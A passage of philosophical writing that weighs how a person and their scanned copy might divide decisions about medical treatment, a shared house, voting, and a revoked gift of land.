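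When a person and their copy are both competent, the best starting point is to let each decide only for themselves. Anna would then decide about her own treatment and the copy about its own reset. But this rule doesn't cover Anna's treatment once she has dementia, so she would need to appoint somebody in advance to decide for her. It also doesn't settle who gets the house, since both remember buying it. Anna could decide this before the scan, while she and the copy are still one person, though the copy might later feel that the decision had taken away its home.

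The rule also helps little with laws, which apply to everyone. If every running copy had a vote, Anna could outvote her whole street on assisted dying by making a hundred copies of herself. Letting only originals vote would leave copies living under laws they had no part in making.

In the Russian's case, the husband decides under this rule, because the land is now his. His wife may still feel that she has betrayed the man she married. The young man could have asked for less than a veto, such as a condition that his older self must hear the copy's arguments and wait a year before revoking the gift. The copy could then remind the older man of what he used to believe, and he would have time to consider whether he had learned something since or had simply grown used to the idea of being rich.
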